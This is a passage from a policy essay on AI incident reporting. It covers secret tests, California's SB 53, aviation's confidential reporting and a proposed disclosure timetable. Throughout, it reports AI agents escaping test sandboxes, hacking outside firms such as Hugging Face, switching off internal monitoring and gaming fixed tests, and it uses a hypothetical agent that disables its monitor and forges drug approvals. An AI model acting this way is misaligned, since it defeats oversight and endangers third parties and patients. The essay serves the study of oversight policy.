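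Suppose passing is worth $2 million and failing costs $3 million. The bank then needs at least a 60% chance of passing to justify investing. Bad assets are less likely to pass, so secrecy deters the bank from investing in many of them. But it also deters a bank with a good asset and a 50% chance of passing, and society loses a worthwhile investment.

The regulator can correct this excess of caution by making the test easier. Leitner and Williams show that when the regulator can set the pass mark freely, complete secrecy is always better than complete disclosure. Sometimes partial disclosure is better still, such as telling the bank only whether the regulator's estimate is high or low, so that the bank avoids the assets most likely to fail. This is useful when banks have a strong appetite for risk. But if one pass mark has to serve very different banks, complete disclosure can be better than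 secrecy.

AI tests with fixed questions are easy to game in this way. A developer that knows the questions can train a model to answer them without making it safer. A model may also search for the answers itself, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Tests that give a model a chance to misbehave have the same weakness. If developers know which monitor a test leaves easy to switch off, they can train a model to leave that one on, but the model may still disable others. Testers have good reason to keep such scenarios secret and to replace any that leak.

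Excessive caution is less of a concern for now, because developers mostly set their own pass marks and can often release a model whatever an outside test shows. That would change if governments could block a release, as the Commons committee proposes. A developer unsure of passing a secret test might then hold back a safe and useful medical model. Regulators could reduce this uncertainty by announcing which dangers a test covers and what counts as a pass, while keeping the questions secret. They might also need different pass marks for a general-purpose chatbot and a specialised biology model.

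Some tests don't need to be secret. If an inspector checks whether two people must approve any copying of a model's weights, a company that prepares by introducing that rule has done what the inspector wanted.

Leitner and Williams's argument is about hiding a test from the firm, so it doesn't support hiding the result from the public. A tester can keep the questions secret and still publish the score. Anthropic's redactions need a different defence, because METR had no secret questions to protect and Anthropic already had all the evidence.

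## Is reluctance to expose weakness what made the AI rules soft?

California's reporting threshold is high, the EU has postponed much of its AI Act, and developers largely decide how much of their test results the public sees. Officials' reluctance to expose weak companies could explain this, but so could lobbying, worry about falling behind other countries, a lack of staff and technical standards, or uncertainty about what should count as an incident.

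These causes should leave different traces:

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Reluctance to expose weak firms | Officials warn that publication would hurt companies or markets, and soften the rules further when a company is in trouble |
| Lobbying | The parts of a rule that change are the parts companies objected to |
| Competition with other countries | Officials point to rivals, and cut expensive duties before cheap ones |
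| Unready agencies and standards | Agencies ask for money, and lawmakers postpone duties instead of dropping them |
| Uncertainty about incidents | Early definitions are vague, and lawmakers revise them as incidents happen |

### The reasons officials gave

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required safety protocols before training, a way to shut a model down, and outside audits. It would also have made redacted safety records public, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

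In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also thought it applied strict standards to even basic uses of a large model and rested on too little evidence. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and warned against curtailing innovation. He did not mention any harm from publishing the safety records.

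Newsom's point about smaller models is hard to reconcile with his signing SB 53 a year later. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold as SB 1047, so it should create the same false sense of security. But it requires much less of developers, which suggests that the burden on companies mattered more to him than which models the bill covered.

In the veto message, the legislature's analyses of SB 53 and the emergency office's testimony of August 2026, no official argues that publishing incidents would harm companies, markets or national standing. The EU's official reasons for its delay don't include this argument either. In the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for the floor vote, the trade association Chamber of Progress makes the closest argument, complaining that detailed public reports raise "legal and reputational risks" for developers.

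Bank supervisors say openly that disclosure can cause runs, as the OCC did in August 2026. An official with the same fear about AI companies would therefore have little reason to hide it, though some might have done so.

In CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Jonathan Snow of the emergency office also volunteered that OpenAI had detected similar behavior from its agents in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack and had not fixed the problem in time. An official trying to protect OpenAI would probably have left that out. Snow also said his office was still evaluating the law's thresholds.

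One reason for California to stay friendly with AI companies is that it uses their products. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the same hearing that California was among the first two states in a company programme that gives governments credits and training. The state's security centre had found 40 vulnerabilities using Anthropic's models. An agency that relies on a company's help may hesitate to embarrass it. Yet once OpenAI was in trouble, California investigated it, sued it and proposed a wider reporting duty, which is the opposite of what a state reluctant to expose weakness would do.

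In any case, a regulator's motives can't explain much about a threshold that legislators wrote.

### Lobbying

The San Francisco Public Press, a local news site, reported that 165 companies and organisations opposed SB 1047. OpenAI hired its first lobbyist in Sacramento in spring 2024, according to KQED. By August, legislators had agreed to let the Attorney General seek civil penalties only after harm had occurred or when a threat was imminent (ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle*). That month, eight Democratic members of Congress from California urged Newsom to veto the bill if it passed, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported. In their letter, they called the bill's concerns "hypothetical", according to Mission Local.

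The Transformer article *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* concludes that Newsom "buckled under industry pressure". He may have, but he may instead have agreed with the industry.

The evidence on SB 53 is better, because the Assembly committee wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Most of the changes came in two rounds of amendments, on August 29 and September 5, 2025:

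| Provision | Earlier draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Largest fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it could lead to safety risks | Reportable only if someone is hurt or killed |
| Risk assessments of internally used models | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Power to change which developers the law covers | Attorney General | Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |
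| Revenue at which the fullest duties begin | $100 million | $500 million |
| Casualties that make a risk catastrophic | More than 100 | More than 50 |

Companies did not get everything they wanted. The casualty figure changed to their disadvantage after the committee's chair questioned it at a hearing. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups had argued that the law should depend on a model's risk rather than its developer's size, but the final version still depends on revenue. The same groups called even the $1 million fine excessive for a paperwork error, and wanted companies to be able to leave out sensitive information without justifying the redactions.

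Nobody has explained who asked for the change on stolen weights. A spokesman for the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, told the San Francisco Public Press that the amendments came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. But Wiener could not recall many of the details, and his staff said they were "unable to answer" questions about who had made particular edits. The Public Press later reported that a legislative committee had released no records of direct communication with Wiener or his staff, citing an exemption that allowed but did not require it to withhold them.

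Lobbying is therefore the best-supported explanation for why California's rule as a whole is soft, but nothing in the record links lobbying to the change that weakened incident reporting most.

The evidence from Europe is more circumstantial. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) cites an analysis by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying. They found that 69% of the European Commission's meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with non-governmental organisations. A campaigner told Soares that at one consultation on AI policy, all but one of the 11 or 12 participants came from industry. At another event, organisers polled the room on which provisions were "unnecessarily burdensome and costly for industry".

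Those numbers show who had access to the Commission but not what companies asked for, and the 69% covers meetings in general, not just those about the delay. If companies had simply dictated the postponement, one might expect incident reporting to have been postponed too, but the EU kept its start date. The exemption for systems already on sale is more suspicious, because it permanently relieves companies of duties that a short delay would only have put off.

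### Competition with other countries

There was certainly concern about California's lead in AI. The Little Hoover Commission, a state watchdog, had reported that the industry could add more than $400 billion to the state's economy by 2030. When a Republican legislator asked Wiener how he knew his bill wouldn't stifle innovation, Wiener replied that a disaster would provoke a much harsher reaction from the public.

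This concern explains why Newsom rejected SB 1047's audits and safety protocols better than it explains a high reporting threshold. An outside audit costs money and may delay a release, while sending the state a "short and plain statement" does neither. A government worried about foreign rivals should also especially want to know when someone has stolen the weights of a leading model, since a rival country is an obvious suspect. Yet California's legislators removed the duty to report such a theft unless it leads to an injury.

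Countries with no leading developer to protect, such as the twenty jurisdictions described earlier, also have gaps in their rules.

### Unready agencies

Running a disclosure scheme can take more of a government's resources than it expects. Stanford RegLab, a research group, gives the example of New York's restaurant grades. Disputes over grades took up time that inspectors would otherwise have spent on the worst restaurants, and administrative judges received a large number of appeals.

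California's Department of Justice expected SB 53 to cost it about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants. The estimate included reviewing incident reports, a job the final law gave to the Office of Emergency Services. The department told legislators it would need new funding to cover the cost.

Investigating a serious incident is expensive too. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). A state agency with a $2 million budget could afford very few such investigations.

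But receiving a report costs much less than investigating it, and $2 million is less than half a percent of the revenue at which SB 53 counts a developer as "large". A staff shortage is a reason to begin later or to investigate only the worst cases, but not much of a reason to exempt companies from reporting a theft.

Legislators first delayed SB 53's audits to give a new industry of AI auditors time to grow, according to an earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. That fits unreadiness well. They then deleted the audits altogether, which fits it less well because auditors would have had until 2030 to prepare. EU lawmakers mostly moved dates, which fits unreadiness better than deletion does.

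### Uncertainty about what counts

At the August hearing, OpenAI's representative, John Lindsay, said he couldn't yet give a categorical answer on whether what happened at Hugging Face was a "loss of control", a term he said had both technical and legal meanings. Guru noted that one of the models involved in Anthropic's own incidents was not a frontier model, so SB 53 would not have covered it whatever it did. She suggested reconsidering how much training makes a model count as a frontier model.

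California's officials began rethinking the definition within months of seeing real cases, as one would expect if they had been unsure about it. In 2025 they had few examples of a model breaking into another company's systems on its own, and Newsom's expert advisers had recommended starting narrowly.

But uncertainty doesn't explain the rule on stolen weights well. Copying a file without permission is one of the easiest AI incidents to define, and legislators had already written a clause that covered it. New York's original bill also covered thefts that showed an increased risk of serious harm, before the state brought its law into line with California's.

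### What would a run on an AI company be?

Even if no official has used the banking arguments to justify secrecy about AI, they could still be good arguments. The most important one is that bad news can destroy a sound bank, because depositors who withdraw late may get nothing.

An AI company's customers aren't in that position. Suppose Norwell publicly discloses the forged approvals and 30 of its 100 hospitals cancel their contracts. The other 70 still have the same software, and none of them gains by leaving before the rest. Some may leave because they think the agent is dangerous, but disclosure is partly meant to produce that kind of market discipline.

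Investors are a closer match to depositors. An AI company that spends more than it earns needs investors to keep investing, and an investor who expects others to stay away may stay away too, since a half-funded company might be unable to pay for its computing. A failed share offering could therefore harm an AI company in some of the ways a run harms a bank. But existing shareholders can only sell their shares to someone else, so they can't withdraw cash from the company as depositors can from a bank. A regulator who hid a safety failure to rescue an offering would also be helping the company sell shares for more than they were worth.

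The disclosures of summer 2026 were an early test, because OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing share offerings that would value them at about $1 trillion each, according to TRT Haber's *Meta’ya ait yapay zeka internete bağlanarak bir şirketi hackledi*. Neither had a public share price that could fall. Anthropic was still making securities filings in November, so its disclosures evidently hadn't ended its plan to sell shares.

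Meta did have a share price, and it was down 0.09% before the market opened on the day after the company admitted that one of its models had broken into another organisation's systems, the news agency dpa-AFX reported in *Meta-Aktie stabil* (2026). This is thin evidence, because it covers only a few hours and Meta makes most of its money from advertising, so investors might not care much about one failed test. News reports of the incidents describe alarm among security researchers and governments but no large loss of customers, although a slow loss would be hard to see from outside.

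The clearest harm to OpenAI came from the state, which subpoenaed and then sued it. A company deciding whether to disclose its next incident may worry more about legal action than about its customers' reaction.

Unlike a bank's losses, an AI incident can also make the company look good. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites Business Insider writer Pranav Dixit, who pointed out that OpenAI gets to say its unreleased models are frighteningly good at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. TRT Haber also mentions commentators who questioned the timing of the companies' announcements. If investors see an escape as proof of a powerful model, publicity may help the company that failed.

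### Does one developer's incident cast doubt on the others?

Trouble at one bank can make depositors doubt others that share its regulator. In AI, one company's disclosure similarly raised doubts about others within weeks, though these doubts turned out to be justified. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs, where it found three incidents, and Meta then announced one of its own. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Anthropic's incidents, Meta's and a separate one at OpenAI all involved the same mistake by Irregular, an outside testing company, which had left a path to the internet open in tests that were supposed to be sealed off. The Hugging Face attack had a different cause. *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* (Griffin and Metz) adds that Meta learned of its incident only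 when Irregular told it.

In Morrison and White's model, silence can save a sound bank from a mistaken loss of confidence. But if OpenAI had stayed silent in this case, Anthropic might not have learned that its own models had been in other organisations' systems. Developers share testers, methods and probably many weaknesses, so news about one developer is useful to the others.

The attack did raise doubts about some companies that had no part in it. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, describes a rush to defend open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI's attacking models weren't open-weight, but safety advocates expected open-weight models to match them within months, and users can sometimes remove open-weight models' safeguards. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and many other companies signed a letter urging the US government not to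 ban open-weight models. A ban would have been a serious loss for developers that had done nothing wrong. But that harm would have come from a government decision, so officials can prevent it by not overreacting and don't need to keep the next incident secret.

### Could attackers use the details?

Chamber of Progress argued that published reports could show criminals where a model's defences are weak. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies worried that criminals or foreign adversaries might steal even the confidential summaries that companies send to the state.

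How much an attacker could learn depends on the incident. Anthropic's models mostly used basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords, that any competent hacker already knows. OpenAI's models escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, and publishing the details before engineers had fixed it would have been reckless. But defenders can use the details too. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026) reports that Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI to release them for others in the industry to study. Security is a weak reason to withhold details indefinitely when the victim of the attack wants them released.

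Security concerns also can't justify hiding the fact that an incident happened. The experts who advised Newsom thought that companies could usually publish general information about risks safely, but should be careful with specific vulnerabilities. The trade groups quoted that passage in their letter opposing SB 53.

### Conviction or strategy?

If companies lobbied for soft rules in 2024 and 2025, their support for stronger ones in 2026 needs explaining. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until after Newsom had signed it. The newsletter AI Central reported that by September 2026, OpenAI wanted mandatory national safety requirements and had dropped its opposition to four California bills.

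AI Central reads this as strategy, because new rules would raise costs for smaller competitors, and a group that releases its model weights openly may have no central organisation for evaluators to visit. The newsletter also complains that the proposed remedies do little about the engineering mistakes that let OpenAI's agents out. Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, noted that some of the companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier.

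There is also some evidence that OpenAI acted out of conviction. It stopped one kind of training on its upcoming models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that OpenAI said the new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company that only wanted to burden its competitors could have asked for the law without slowing itself down. But another escape before a share offering would have been very expensive, so OpenAI also had a financial reason to be cautious.

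The wording of OpenAI's request to California is more revealing than its general support for regulation. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor for conduct that could get past "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face break-in, which the public already knew about, but not the theft of OpenAI's own weights or agents switching off monitoring inside the company, as OpenAI's agents did that autumn.

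## When do confidential and staged reporting help, and when do they hide problems?

If an AI agent switches off a monitor inside its developer's offices, officials will probably hear about it only from the developer. Confidential reporting gives the developer a reason to tell them, and staged disclosure lets the public find out later. Aviation, central banking and software security have used these arrangements for decades.

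### A company's decision to report

A company that discovers an incident can report it or keep quiet. Let c_r be the total cost of reporting it. If the company keeps quiet, there is a probability q that the incident comes out anyway, through a victim, a journalist or an employee. The company then bears the cost of public exposure, c, and a penalty for hiding the incident, f. A company that cares only about money will report if:

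c_r < q(c + f)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hidden incident has a 20% chance of coming out (q = 0.2). The company loses 100 if the incident becomes public, plus a penalty of 50 if it is caught hiding it. Hiding the incident then loses the company 0.2 × (100 + 50) = 30 on average. If the regulator publishes every report under the company's name, the company loses 100 by reporting, so it hides the incident.

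Suppose a firm would lose 100 if an incident became public. Confidential reporting might cut its expected loss from reporting to 20, because there would still be a 20% chance of the incident coming out some other way.

| Rule | Cost of reporting | Cost of keeping quiet | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named public reports, penalty for hiding | 100 | 30 | Keep quiet |
| Confidential reports, penalty for hiding | 20 | 30 | Report |
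| Confidential reports, no penalty for hiding | 20 | 20 | No preference |

With these numbers, confidentiality alone leaves the company equally well off whether it reports the problem or hides it. To have a reason to report, the company also needs a penalty to avoid or something to gain, such as lenient treatment or help fixing the problem. A penalty could work without confidentiality, but it would have to exceed 400, or four times the loss from exposure.

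Incidents that are unlikely to come out are the hardest to learn about, because companies gain little by reporting them. If q falls to 1%, confidential reporting saves the company an expected 0.5, which might not cover the legal fees for drafting the report. Some companies will report anyway, out of conscience or for a good relationship with officials.

### Aviation's reporting system

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a controller's clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

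The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975 and received no reports in the first six months. *Safety through confidentiality*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), explains that the airline pilots' union objected to reports going to the FAA, which can fine pilots and suspend their licences. In April 1976, NASA, which has no such power, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) with FAA funding.

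FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how the program protects people who file reports. Each report has a strip with the reporter's name on it. NASA stamps the strip with the time, returns it to the reporter and keeps no copy. The reporter can then prove that they filed a report, and NASA has no name to leak. NASA also removes other identifying details, so many incidents in the database are listed at a made-up airport called ZZZ. The FAA has promised not to ask who filed a report and not to use the reports to punish anyone.

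The FAA may still learn of a violation from another source. It can then record the violation, but it won't fine the person or suspend their licence if all of these are true:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the person is unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person reported to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

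Pilots who report can therefore avoid a suspension they would risk by keeping quiet. Confidentiality alone doesn't provide this incentive.

NASA's reporting system does not protect reports of accidents or crimes. NASA passes those reports to investigators with the names included. A similar system for AI could protect Norwell when it reports that its agent forged approvals, since nobody was hurt, but not if the agent had killed a patient. The system would also need a rule for hacking by agents. Hacking is a crime when a person does it, but it is less clear how to treat a company whose agent did it without being told to.

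The system received 94,302 reports in 2017, according to AOPA, and more than 106,000 in 2023, according to NASA. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month. It has received more than 2.3 million reports in all, and NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

NASA has also sent more than 8,150 alerts to organisations that could fix a hazard. For example, pilots reported dazzling light from the mirrors of a solar power plant in the California desert. After NASA sent an alert, the mirrors eventually stopped pointing into the sky.

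Immunity could be an important reason for reporting, since about 58% of reports may involve broken rules. AOPA calls it a myth that most people file reports to gain immunity, because the other 42% have nothing to do with broken rules.

Only about 7% of the system's reports go into its online database, and in 2018 the system's retiring director said its funding had been flat since 1997. The number of reports can't show whether flying is becoming more dangerous, because it can also rise when people fly more or report more willingly.

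### Missed warnings near Washington

A reporting system can collect good evidence that nobody uses. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, found that pilots and controllers had reported similar close calls for years.

Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, reports that one confidential programme for airline pilots held 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport from February 2020 to October 2024. ASRS and several other systems held more. Automated tracking recorded far more encounters because it didn't depend on anyone filling in a form. From October 2021 to December 2024, helicopters and airplanes came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically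 of each other about 390 times a month, for a total of 15,214 according to FlightGlobal. Most of these encounters would not have looked like emergencies to the pilots, so the pilot reports and the tracking data measure somewhat different things.

The airline's safety checks could not have caught the whole pattern, because the airline had its own pilots' reports but not the tracking data. The Army didn't take part in the main data-sharing programme. The FAA had access to nearly all of this data and still missed the danger. Its software flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and its reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision.

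Part of the problem was how the FAA read the reports. According to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*, NTSB staff told the board that the FAA mostly reviewed events one at a time and asked whether anyone had broken a rule. They also said that managers "often discouraged filing reports because it made the facility look bad". This is unusually direct evidence that officials avoided bad news to protect their own reputation, though it concerns managers at air traffic facilities, not the people who run ASRS.

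NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) adds that the FAA did not act on recommendations from local controllers and helicopter operators. Confidentiality had achieved its aim of getting people to speak up. But an AI agency that copied only the confidentiality could collect hundreds of reports about agents disabling their monitors and treat each as an isolated case.

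### Combining a duty with protection

EU Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, controllers, mechanics and other aviation workers to report within 72 hours any event that may pose a significant risk to safety. Their employer then has another 72 hours to notify the authorities. If its analysis finds a safety risk, the employer must send preliminary results within 30 days of the original report and should normally finish the analysis within three months.

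The regulation also protects the people who report. An employer may not punish staff for what they report, and governments normally may not bring proceedings over an unintentional violation they know about only from a report. These protections don't cover wilful misconduct or a serious disregard of an obvious risk, and national criminal law still applies. The United States has no equally general duty, and Aerossurance's *NASA ASRS at 40 and the Continued Challenge of Timeliness* notes that the voluntary ASRS fills part of the gap.

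The EU's aviation rules thus make it riskier to hide a problem and safer to admit one. America's 2022 law on cyberattacks does much the same for companies by requiring them to report attacks and barring enforcement based on the reports. The state AI laws control less carefully who receives the information. California exempts incident reports from public records requests, but its emergency office can share them with other state agencies. In Illinois, the Attorney General will receive them directly. Developers may hesitate to write frankly to an official who could sue them, just as pilots hesitated to write to the FAA.

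However, giving AI companies the kind of immunity used in aviation would be risky. ASRS mostly excuses individuals for honest mistakes, but OpenAI deliberately chose, as a company, to switch off its models' safeguards for a hacking test. If a short confidential report had protected it from any penalty, California would have had less power to make it change its practices. A narrower protection would stop officials from using the report itself as evidence but let them investigate the incident by other means.

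### India's proposed database

The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), drafted by a committee that the country's IT ministry appointed, recommend a national database of AI incidents to which companies, public bodies and individuals could report voluntarily. Reports would be confidential, and people would be encouraged to submit them "without the threat of penalties". Sector regulators could run smaller databases that feed into the national one, using a common format so that officials can compare cases.

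The plan is still at an early stage. In January 2026, two months after the guidelines came out, the government's Principal Scientific Adviser published a white paper suggesting that the government consider such a database (reported in Aryan, 2026, *Govt should consider national database for AI incidents*). There is no record yet of whether companies would use it.

A regulator can promise not to punish companies for reporting incidents and still punish them for hiding incidents. India's guidelines propose the promise without a duty to report, which puts companies in the last row of the earlier table, where they would have no financial reason to hide an incident from the database or to report it. The committee suggests rewards for companies that adopt voluntary safeguards, including official recognition and access to supervised trials with some legal immunity. Offering these rewards for incident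 reports could give companies a reason to report. The committee also expects that some voluntary measures may become compulsory as the industry matures.

India's telecoms industry shows why voluntary reporting may not be enough. In *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) write that operators are often reluctant to disclose AI failures publicly because of commercial sensitivity and reputational risk. Indian law covers cyberattacks and data breaches, but not failures such as an AI spam filter blocking genuine calls. Agarwal, who works for India's telecoms department, and Nene propose making reporting compulsory for high-risk failures and anonymising the data.

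### Naming borrowers two years later

Confidentiality can also expire. The US Federal Reserve lends to banks that are short of cash, but banks may avoid these loans if borrowing makes them look weak. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 therefore requires the Federal Reserve to publish each borrower's name and the size of its loan, but only about two years after the loan is made. Banks that borrowed in March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed, could expect their names to be published in March 2025.

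The delay is meant to keep depositors from leaving banks that are named as borrowers, as happened in the Great Depression. In 1932 a new federal agency, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, began lending to troubled banks in secret. Congress soon required it to report the names of new borrowers, and newspapers began printing them that August. Because the published lists were incomplete, Sriya Anbil (2018), in *Managing Stigma During a Financial Crisis*, could compare banks whose borrowing became public with banks whose borrowing stayed secret. She found that the named banks lost more deposits than the others.

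Both groups had asked for help, so weakness alone explains the difference poorly. The effect might be smaller today, because depositors had more to fear in 1932, before federal deposit insurance existed.

A two-year delay is long enough for most banks to recover or fail. The public can then judge whether the central bank lent sensibly, although the information comes too late to help anyone choose a bank. The delay may still be justified if it prevents a run. An AI company's customers have no similar reason to run, so the better reason to delay AI disclosures is that some details could help an attacker.

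### Fixing software before publishing the flaw

Security researchers have long used delays for this purpose. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately. The maker prepares a fix, and the researcher and maker publish the details once users can protect themselves. If the researcher published at once, criminals could use the flaw while every copy of the program was still vulnerable.

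A software maker might never fix a flaw if the researcher who found it promised to keep it secret indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, therefore normally gives makers 90 days to release a fix before it publishes the details. If the maker releases a fix in time, the team waits another 30 days so users can install it. If the maker misses the deadline, the team publishes anyway. When criminals are already using the flaw, the maker gets only seven days.

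Publicity appears to speed up repairs. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that at any moment a vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix once the flaw was public. That supports having a deadline, though it doesn't show that 90 days is the right one.

In 2025 Project Zero started a trial of earlier announcements. Within about a week of telling a maker about a flaw, it publishes the maker's name, the product and the date the deadline expires, but no technical details. This lets users know early that a problem exists without giving attackers much help in exploiting it. AI regulators could likewise announce a problem early and hold back the details that would help someone exploit it.

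The problems behind AI incidents are often harder to fix than software flaws. An engineer may be able to fix a program by changing a few lines of code, but an agent's tendency to disable monitors may come from its training, and retraining could take months and might not work. If publication had to wait for a complete fix, the public might never hear about the problem. An AI disclosure rule therefore needs a publication deadline even more than a software rule does.

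### A timetable for an AI incident

The illustrative timetable below combines these precedents and applies them to Norwell's drug-ordering agent. No current law requires all of it.

| Time after discovery | Recipient | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | The regulator and every hospital using the agent | The agent can disable its monitor and forge approvals, so staff should check recent orders by hand |
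| 15 days | The regulator | The sequence of events, the safeguards that failed, and the 3 bad test runs in 200 |
| 30 days | Other developers and testing companies | A description of the fault and how to look for it, without Norwell's name |
| 90 days | The public | Norwell's name, what happened and what it has changed, without details that would help an attacker |
| One year | The public | The cause and the remaining technical details, apart from any that are still dangerous |

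The 24-hour notice is for emergencies, such as when another overdose could kill a patient. Where nobody is in immediate danger, the first notice could wait 72 hours, as New York's law will allow. The 15-day report matches the usual deadlines in California and under Article 73 of the EU AI Act. Those laws leave out most of the later steps.

A company that doesn't start saving evidence on the first day will have little to put in its later reports. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, asked 23 experts what investigators need to know after an attack on an AI agent. Their list includes the tools the agent used, what it read from and wrote to its memory, and how much it could do without permission. Much of this can't be reconstructed later if nobody recorded it.

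The experts also warned that reports could leak and that attackers might target the reporting system. The first notice should therefore contain only what people need to act. The regulator can tell hospitals to check their orders without having a working method for defeating Norwell's monitor.

If Norwell signs up new hospitals at the rate assumed earlier, forty in six months, about twenty will buy the agent during the 90 days before the public account appears. Norwell should have to tell each of them about the incident before they sign.

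### Anonymity among five companies

Removing a company's name from a report protects it only if the report could be about many different companies. In February 2026, airline and air taxi pilots alone sent ASRS 4,695 reports, so a reader has little chance of working out who wrote any one of them. California's yearly report on AI incidents will draw on a far smaller group. If the law's main duties cover about five large developers, a reader who knows nothing else has a one-in-five chance of guessing which company an incident involved. One of the other developers can rule itself out, so its chance is one in four.

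Almost any detail makes the company easier to identify. If the report mentions that the model was open-weight, or that the incident happened just before a major release, only one company may fit. Journalists can also ask all five companies. If four deny it and the fifth declines to comment, people can infer that it was the fifth. Banks that stayed silent would be exposed in the same way if healthy banks could publish their ratings. Anonymised data about Indian telecoms has a similar weakness, because a handful of operators serve nearly all of the country's mobile customers.

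Publishing only a count of incidents would protect the companies but reveal very little. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a rising count may mean that AI has become more dangerous, that people are using it more, or that they are reporting more of what goes wrong. For self-driving cars, the researchers could compare collisions with miles driven, because California requires companies to report both. A count of AI incidents would need a similar measure of use, such as the hours that agents had worked.

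Anonymity is more practical for employees. A large developer has many engineers and testers, and a body with no power to punish them could take their reports and remove their names. Employees may also notice things that software misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. But if only three engineers have seen a particular log, their employer can quickly work out who reported it.

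Employee reports would be especially useful for near misses, since Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting reports of near misses in AI. Some organisations publish theirs voluntarily. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents in ten evaluation runs, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. Few similar events inside a company would meet the legal threshold for a report, so officials may depend on staff to learn about them.

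### People who need a warning

A confidential report helps only the people its recipient is allowed to tell. Before the TWA crash, only one airline's pilots knew about the confusing approach. SB 53 could create the same situation, because it doesn't require anyone to notify the people an incident affects.

An anonymous alert is enough when several companies share a weakness, such as the path to the internet that the testing company Irregular left open. A warning to check for such a path would have helped every developer that used outside testers, without having to name the company that first discovered the mistake.

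The same alert wouldn't help much if the danger came from one company's product. If a hospital were told only that "a drug-ordering agent" had forged approvals, it would have to check every such agent it used, or guess that the warning was about one it didn't use. Hospitals need the name of the product, even if Norwell would prefer to keep it confidential. The regulator could first send the name only to customers, but with a hundred hospitals on the list, it should expect the news to get out.

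### When the delay outlasts the model

A bank that borrowed from the central bank two years ago is usually still the same bank, but an AI model may no longer be available after a few months, like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. After a two-year delay, the public might learn about the dangers of a model that nobody could use or test any more.

Evidence can be deleted before anyone notices an incident. The EU AI Act requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker who tampers with an agent gradually might go unnoticed for longer, and a company that kept its logs only for the minimum period would already have deleted the early ones. A rule that allows a long delay before publication should therefore require companies to keep the evidence until the final report is out.

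Relying on the press doesn't avoid delay either. Abraham and colleagues studied self-driving data from a public database built on media reports, where incidents took an average of 170 days to appear.

Withdrawing a model also gives its developer an easy reason to say that the matter is closed, even though the fault may survive in later models because developers often reuse training methods and monitoring software. If Norwell replaces its agent after two months with a new version trained in the same way, the 90-day wait no longer makes sense. The regulator should publish the account before the new version goes on sale, so that hospitals can ask whether the new version still switches off its monitor.

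## What stops a regulator from sitting on what it knows?

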